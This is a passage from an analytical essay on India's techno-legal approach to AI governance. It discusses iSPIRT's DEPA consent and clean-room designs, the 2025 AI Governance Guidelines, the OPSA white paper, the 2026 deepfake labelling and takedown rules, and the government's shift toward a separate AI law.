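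In the same post, iSPIRT conceded that techno-legal methods "may not be suited to directly assign liability" on their own. It now proposes only that courts use the ledger to help reconstruct events and decide who is to blame. This is closer to Matthan's position than the tone of the exchange suggests, because he rejected the idea that a technical record could settle that question.

### Consent when data train a model

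The handbook of October 2026 started another argument over whether individual consent can protect people whose records train AI. In its reply to critics, iSPIRT says consent alone cannot do this, citing a Canadian stroke registry. In 2004, hospitals had to obtain each patient's consent before adding even de-identified records to the registry. Among patients who consented, 6.9 percent died in hospital, compared with 21.7 percent of the others. A model trained only on patients who consented would have learned little about the sickest patients.

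Consent is also hard to withdraw after training. A bank can stop sending statements when a customer withdraws consent, but developers have no reliable way to remove one person's influence from a large model without retraining it. Nor does consent stop a model from memorising a phone number. Differential privacy limits such memorisation whether or not the person consented.

Matthan shares some of these doubts. In October 2024 he argued in his newsletter, Ex Machina, that privacy law relies too heavily on consent and that tort law might deal better with today's harms. The industry body IAMAI has gone further, asking the government to consider exempting companies from the DPDP Act when they use personal data solely to develop AI, according to Inc42's *IAMAI Flags Concerns Over DPDP Act Clause Impacting AI Model Training*. The exemption would remove a protection without requiring clean rooms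 or differential privacy in its place.

The stroke registry shows that asking everyone to opt in can distort the data, but not that patients should have no say. Hospitals could instead include records unless a patient objects, which would probably lose far fewer of the sickest patients. A patient may also object for reasons other than the risk of being identified. She might not want to help build a model that insurers will use to charge more to people with her illness. Differential privacy doesn't address that objection, because it is designed to let a model learn general patterns about groups such as people with her illness.

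iSPIRT's position on the law is unsettled. In an earlier post its volunteers wrote that clean rooms eliminate the need for consent to data sharing, but after the handbook appeared they wrote that consent should remain wherever the law requires it. The second position is safer. DEPA Training is meant for de-identified records, yet the handbook itself argues that simple anonymisation fails because people can be re-identified. If a hospital's records can still be traced to patients, the DPDP Act probably covers them, and the hospital needs a legal basis for using them however secure the clean room is.

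Critics also said that the design would benefit institutions more than the people whose data they hold. iSPIRT's answer is data collaboratives, organisations that would negotiate with AI developers on behalf of many contributors. But iSPIRT says most of these would be for-profit companies that collect fees from developers and pay data providers, such as hospitals. Patients would receive a share only if the contracts included one.

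iSPIRT has a better reply to the complaint that clean rooms already exist elsewhere. It cites a brain tumour project led by Penn Medicine, in which 71 institutions spent years negotiating separate agreements and connecting their systems. UPI didn't invent the QR code either, and its value came from getting every bank to use the same rules. Standard contracts could save hospitals a lot of time in the same way, if enough of them adopt the contracts.

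### Three harms

The designs work best against unauthorised use of health records. Suppose a hospital lets a start-up train a tuberculosis model on its records, and someone at the start-up wants to use them to market insurance. Under DEPA Training, the start-up never receives readable records, the clean room rejects any program the contract doesn't allow, and the logs record which programs ran. Hospital staff could still copy the records and sell them outside the system, but the start-up no longer needs a copy, which removes one common route to misuse.

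The three DEPA designs would not stop someone from downloading an image model and using a home computer to make a deepfake video of a neighbour from a few social media photographs. He would not ask a bank or hospital for data, so nobody would check a consent artefact, and he would have no reason to write an entry in AI Chain. iSPIRT's *DEPA AI Chain* acknowledges that people outside the chain can ignore its rules, and that the chain cannot confirm whether content depicts reality. News organisations could use the chain's records to prove that their own videos are authentic, but this would not help the neighbour much, since most genuine home videos would have no record either. The government's 2025 guidelines ask industry to explore techno-legal ways to authenticate content, according to the law firm JSA (2025).

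In the third case, everyone follows the rules. A widow asks a state welfare assistant whether she qualifies for a pension. She gives valid consent and the assistant reads the correct records, but it wrongly tells her she does not qualify. AI Chain would record which version of the assistant answered, when it answered, and which department was responsible. It would not stop the mistake, because neither the consent check nor the log tests whether an answer is correct.

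If officials later discovered that version 3.2 misread the pension rules, they could still use the record to find everyone who had used that version and review their cases. The widow might have more trouble proving her own case, because the basic log leaves out the assistant's answer. She would need a screenshot, or the department would have to store the conversation separately, which would create the privacy risk that AI Chain's designers wanted to avoid. And if she believes the assistant and never applies, the department may not learn that the assistant was wrong.

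## How India's AI policy uses the approach

The Indian government has adopted the techno-legal approach to AI but made little of it compulsory. The main document is the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), written by a committee appointed by the IT ministry (MeitY). The committee concluded that India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage" because existing laws on data protection, consumer protection and crime could deal with many of the risks. It wanted techno-legal measures to "buttress" those laws.

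### What the Guidelines ask for

The committee describes a techno-legal approach as one in which "digital architecture enforces what law requires". It thinks the approach suits content authentication, privacy tools for AI development, and transparency in automated decisions that affect someone's life or livelihood. It would generally use such measures only where regulators have a clear objective and many people stand to benefit. It adds that measures already tested tend to work best, which favours consent artefacts, which banks use every day, over a proposal such as AI Chain.

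The *India AI Governance Guidelines* present digital public infrastructure, such as existing identity and payment systems, as a way for developers to build cheaper AI services. The committee also expects those services to gain privacy and auditability from the infrastructure. These benefits would have limits, because Aadhaar's restrictions on identity data do not affect whether a welfare assistant's answers are right.

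The committee is more cautious about DEPA Training, iSPIRT's design for training models in clean rooms. It thinks the design could make the use of personal data easier to audit, but warns that privacy tools can make models perform worse and that the design has only "a limited role" once a model is trained. It therefore also wants audits for bias, ways of explaining AI decisions, and specific regulation of high-risk uses.

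Most of what the committee asks of companies is voluntary:

| Measure | What the committee recommends |
|---|---|
| Existing laws | Companies must obey them, and regulators should enforce them promptly |
| Codes, standards and self-certification | Voluntary, though regulators may later make some compulsory |
| Privacy tools, bias detection and other techno-legal measures | Companies should "explore" them |
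| Reports of AI incidents | Encouraged, without the threat of penalties |
| Complaints procedures | Compulsory |
| Human oversight | Required especially in sensitive sectors with critical infrastructure |

Even the last two rows are recommendations, which are not binding until a ministry or regulator acts on them. To encourage companies to adopt the voluntary measures, the committee suggests government certification, technical help and access to regulatory sandboxes, where firms can test products with some legal immunity. It advises regulators to avoid licences and mandatory approvals unless they are necessary.

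It also recommends two new bodies. An AI Governance Group, chaired by the Principal Scientific Adviser, would coordinate policy across government, and a Technology and Policy Expert Committee would advise the group. The existing AI Safety Institute would test systems and draft standards, and regulators such as the Reserve Bank would remain responsible for enforcement. The suggested members of the Governance Group are all government departments, regulators and official advisory bodies, so the people affected by public AI systems would have no seat.

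### Who wrote the policy

Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, an engineering university, chaired the drafting committee. Its members included Rahul Matthan and iSPIRT co-founder Sharad Sharma, so the committee had both sides of the argument over using DEPA to assign blame. Sharma had also served on the subcommittee that prepared the January 2025 draft, which Matthan attacked for proposing to give everyone involved in AI a permanent identity. The final Guidelines omit that proposal. Matthan may have persuaded his colleagues to drop it, but the government had also received more than 2,500 submissions on the draft.

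Varma was not on the committee. The committee cites a paper by Matthan and two colleagues when it discusses digital public infrastructure, and its references on techno-legal measures include Matthan's newsletter and iSPIRT's FAQ.

In December 2025 the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser (OPSA) held a roundtable on techno-legal regulation with iSPIRT and IIT Madras. People from both partners had already served on the drafting committee. OPSA followed with a white paper on 23 January 2026, which a publications list from the Indian Institute of Science credits to Jain, Thakur and Agarwal.

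The government often cites Aadhaar and UPI as proof that the approach works. Varma's systems are therefore important to the government's case for its policy, but this does not show that he helped write the policy.

### The white paper

The white paper, *Strengthening AI Governance Through Techno-Legal Framework*, has no legal force. Free Press Journal's *Indian Govt Unveils White Paper On Techno-Legal Framework To Strengthen AI Governance* quotes an official description of the white paper series as "explanatory knowledge documents". Werner's *India Unveils Techno-Legal Framework to Embed Governance Into AI Systems by Design* (2026) reports that the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser wants to build legal safeguards into AI systems. The safeguards cover five stages: collecting data, protecting data in use, training and assessing the model, running it, and controlling AI agents, which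 can take actions as well as answer questions.

The stages need different safeguards. A bank building a loan adviser, for example, could check customers' consent when it collects their records, then keep those records in a clean room while its software uses them. After training, it could test whether the model treats similar applicants alike. Once customers start using the adviser, the bank could screen its answers for private information. If the bank later lets the adviser move money, it will need a new safeguard, such as requiring a person to approve each payment above a set amount.

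*Top 14 Insights from "Techno Legal Whitepaper on Strengthening AI Governance"*, a summary by the law firm AMLEGALS, lists four foundations for the framework: standard automated checks, audit trails, cheap compliance through public infrastructure, and readiness for future technology.

OPSA accepts that safeguards can conflict. The Independent Directors Databank (2026) summarises two of the trade-offs in the white paper: privacy against model performance, and fairness against data minimisation. The second is awkward for a policy that takes as a model Aadhaar, which has few data fields. A bank that doesn't know its applicants' caste will find it hard to test whether its loan model discriminates by caste. OPSA recommends that organisations document the risks they considered and the choice they made. This would help an auditor understand the bank's decision, but wouldn't settle which choice the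 bank should make.

DT Next's *Flagging governance risks* reports that OPSA's white paper found that existing laws were having trouble keeping pace with AI and that enforcement came largely after the harm. The white paper still favoured technical controls anchored in existing law, together with voluntary commitments. It did not propose a standalone AI law, as Bansal (2026) explained in *Why India's Latest AI Governance White Paper Rejects a Standalone AI Law*. According to Lokmat Times, the government would offer financial, technical and regulatory incentives to companies that do well.

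The main advantage of technical controls over lawsuits is that they could act before anyone gets hurt. But a company can leave out any control that existing law doesn't require, and the companies least interested in safety are the least likely to respond to a certificate or a subsidy.

### Deepfakes and the three-hour rule

The government was much firmer about deepfakes. The Guidelines had proposed an expert committee to develop standards for showing where content came from. In February 2026, three months later, the government amended its IT rules to make several technical measures compulsory.

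The amended rules apply to AI-made or altered audio and video that appears real. They exclude routine editing, accessibility improvements and good-faith educational or design work, as The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026) reports. A company that offers a tool for making synthetic media has to label the output prominently and, "to the extent technically feasible", embed permanent metadata that includes an identifier for the tool. Large social media platforms have to ask users whether an upload is synthetic, use technical means to check the answer, and label the upload if it is.

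Platforms must remove unlawful content within three hours of an order from a court or an authorised official, down from 36 hours. For some complaints from individuals, including those about intimate images and impersonation, the limit fell from 24 hours to two.

A platform that breaks these rules risks losing its safe harbour, the legal immunity it normally has for what its users post. It could then face legal action over a user's deepfake as well as over its own conduct. The person who made the deepfake can still be prosecuted under ordinary criminal law. Companies whose AI generates the content may never have had this immunity. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* say that safe harbour probably does not cover many such systems, and ask the government to clarify the law.

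These rules cover a harm that the DEPA designs do not. Someone at home who makes a deepfake of a neighbour probably needs a platform to spread the video. The neighbour can complain to the platform, which has two hours to act. The rules do much less if the person who made the video sends it through an encrypted messaging service, whose operator cannot read the messages.

Labels are easier to avoid than takedowns. Software running on a home computer may not add a label, and anyone can remove the metadata by recording a video off a screen. The Guidelines acknowledge that malicious users can get around such safeguards. Platforms therefore need detectors to catch users who lie about their uploads, but even a good detector wrongly flags many videos when most are genuine.

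Suppose a platform receives a million videos, of which 10,000 are synthetic, and its detector classifies 99 percent of each kind correctly. The detector flags 9,900 synthetic videos, but it also flags 9,900 of the 990,000 genuine ones, so half of the videos it flags are genuine. A false label on a genuine recording of police violence, for example, could do a lot of damage.

The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, objected that the short deadlines leave no time for meaningful human review and push platforms to remove too much automatically. The government defends the deadlines on the grounds that people believe deepfakes and act on them. IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw said that people "get lured into doing wrong things", according to Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). Two hours is reasonable for a fake sexual video, which a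 moderator can usually recognise. A three-hour limit is harder to justify for political satire, because someone has to judge whether the order is lawful, and a platform that fears losing its immunity will rarely contest it.

Critics also fear surveillance. The embedded identifier protects users by pointing to the tool rather than the person who used it. But a company that keeps account records could often work out who made a particular video, and investigators could use the identifier to learn which company to ask. The Internet Freedom Foundation also objected that platforms could reveal a user's identity to a private complainant without a court's approval. Requiring a judge's permission would answer much of this concern and need not delay the video's removal.

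The government has since proposed going further, with a label that stays visible throughout a video. That would help viewers who start watching halfway through, though people could still crop the label out.

### Is design plus existing law enough?

Supporters of the current policy argue that software can check a rule at every transaction, even when there are few regulators. They also say that agencies can update guidance faster than Parliament can amend a statute, and that small companies can experiment without first paying for licences and lawyers. The drafting committee adds that voluntary measures produce evidence about what works, which the government can use if it later writes binding rules.

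IT for Change, a non-profit based in Bengaluru, objects that light regulation leaves the power of large companies intact. The drafting committee does list market concentration as a source of systemic risk, and in the foreword IT Secretary S. Krishnan complains that a few global players control most of the computing power, data and models.

The government has responded by helping Indian competitors. By August 2025 it was offering more than 38,000 AI chips at subsidised rates and supporting four start-ups building Indian models, with credits and funding for up to 25 percent of their computing costs. This may give customers more choice, but it places no new duty on dominant companies, and an Indian start-up that rents computing power from a foreign cloud company still depends on that company. IT for Change has the stronger argument, because a system that proves a company followed the rules does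 not reduce the company's size or bargaining power.

Others want binding duties that apply before a system is deployed. In *From Guidelines to Law*, Pattanaik (2026) argues that India should build on its digital public infrastructure but borrow the risk-based design of the European Union's AI Act, which puts the strictest requirements on the most dangerous uses. He also wants the law to hold the state to the same standard as business. This would be a change, since the Digital Personal Data Protection Act lets the central government exempt public bodies.

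Jitin Prasada, a junior IT minister, said that the Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI, according to ANI's *india ai governance guidelines* page. This is true in that existing laws still apply. But the drafting committee says only that high-risk uses "may require additional safeguards", and it sets out no general test that such systems must pass before launch.

Under current policy, a widow whom an AI welfare assistant wrongly refuses a pension might be able to complain, if the department has a complaints procedure and she suspects a mistake. Requiring the department to test the assistant on a few hundred known pension cases before launch could catch the error before it affected her. This would cost a government department little and would not hold back private innovation. The same requirement could seriously burden a small company with a low-risk product, so the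 case for compulsory testing is strongest for public services and for private decisions that people cannot easily avoid, such as credit scoring.

Compulsory testing could work alongside technical safeguards. A law could require high-risk systems to have an audit trail or a bias test and leave engineers to build it, as the IT rules already do with labels.

### The move towards an AI law

Officials began to change their minds soon after the white paper appeared. In April 2026, *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) reported that a new AI Governance and Economic Group would push for a single legal framework covering companies that develop language models and chatbots. In early July, Krishnan, who had written the foreword to the Guidelines eight months earlier, said that "probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation" (The Pioneer).

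Later that month, Ojha reported in *AI पर सख्त नियमों की तैयारी!* (2026), in Business Standard's Hindi edition, that the law might include a broad risk framework for companies launching AI services in India. The government was also reviewing safe harbour. If the government adopted the framework, companies would have duties when they launched a service, which is close to what supporters of binding rules want.

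On 8 October Vaishnaw promised to release, within a month, a consultation paper that would be the basis for a techno-legal regulatory framework, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026). He said that legislation alone could not govern AI, and that industry would have to take the main responsibility for tackling its risks. Two weeks later he told the NDTV World Summit that those risks now warranted a law, as EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026) reported. The two statements are consistent if the law makes technical safeguards compulsory, but Vaishnaw has not said which safeguards it would require or who would check them.

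The paper missed its deadline. Hindustan Times reported on 6 December that the ministry blamed developments in advanced AI models (*MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed*, 2026). The delay gives some support to the argument that legislation cannot keep up with the technology. But the Guidelines' judgement that India needed no separate law also went out of date within a year, and companies can ignore the voluntary measures while the government revises its paper.
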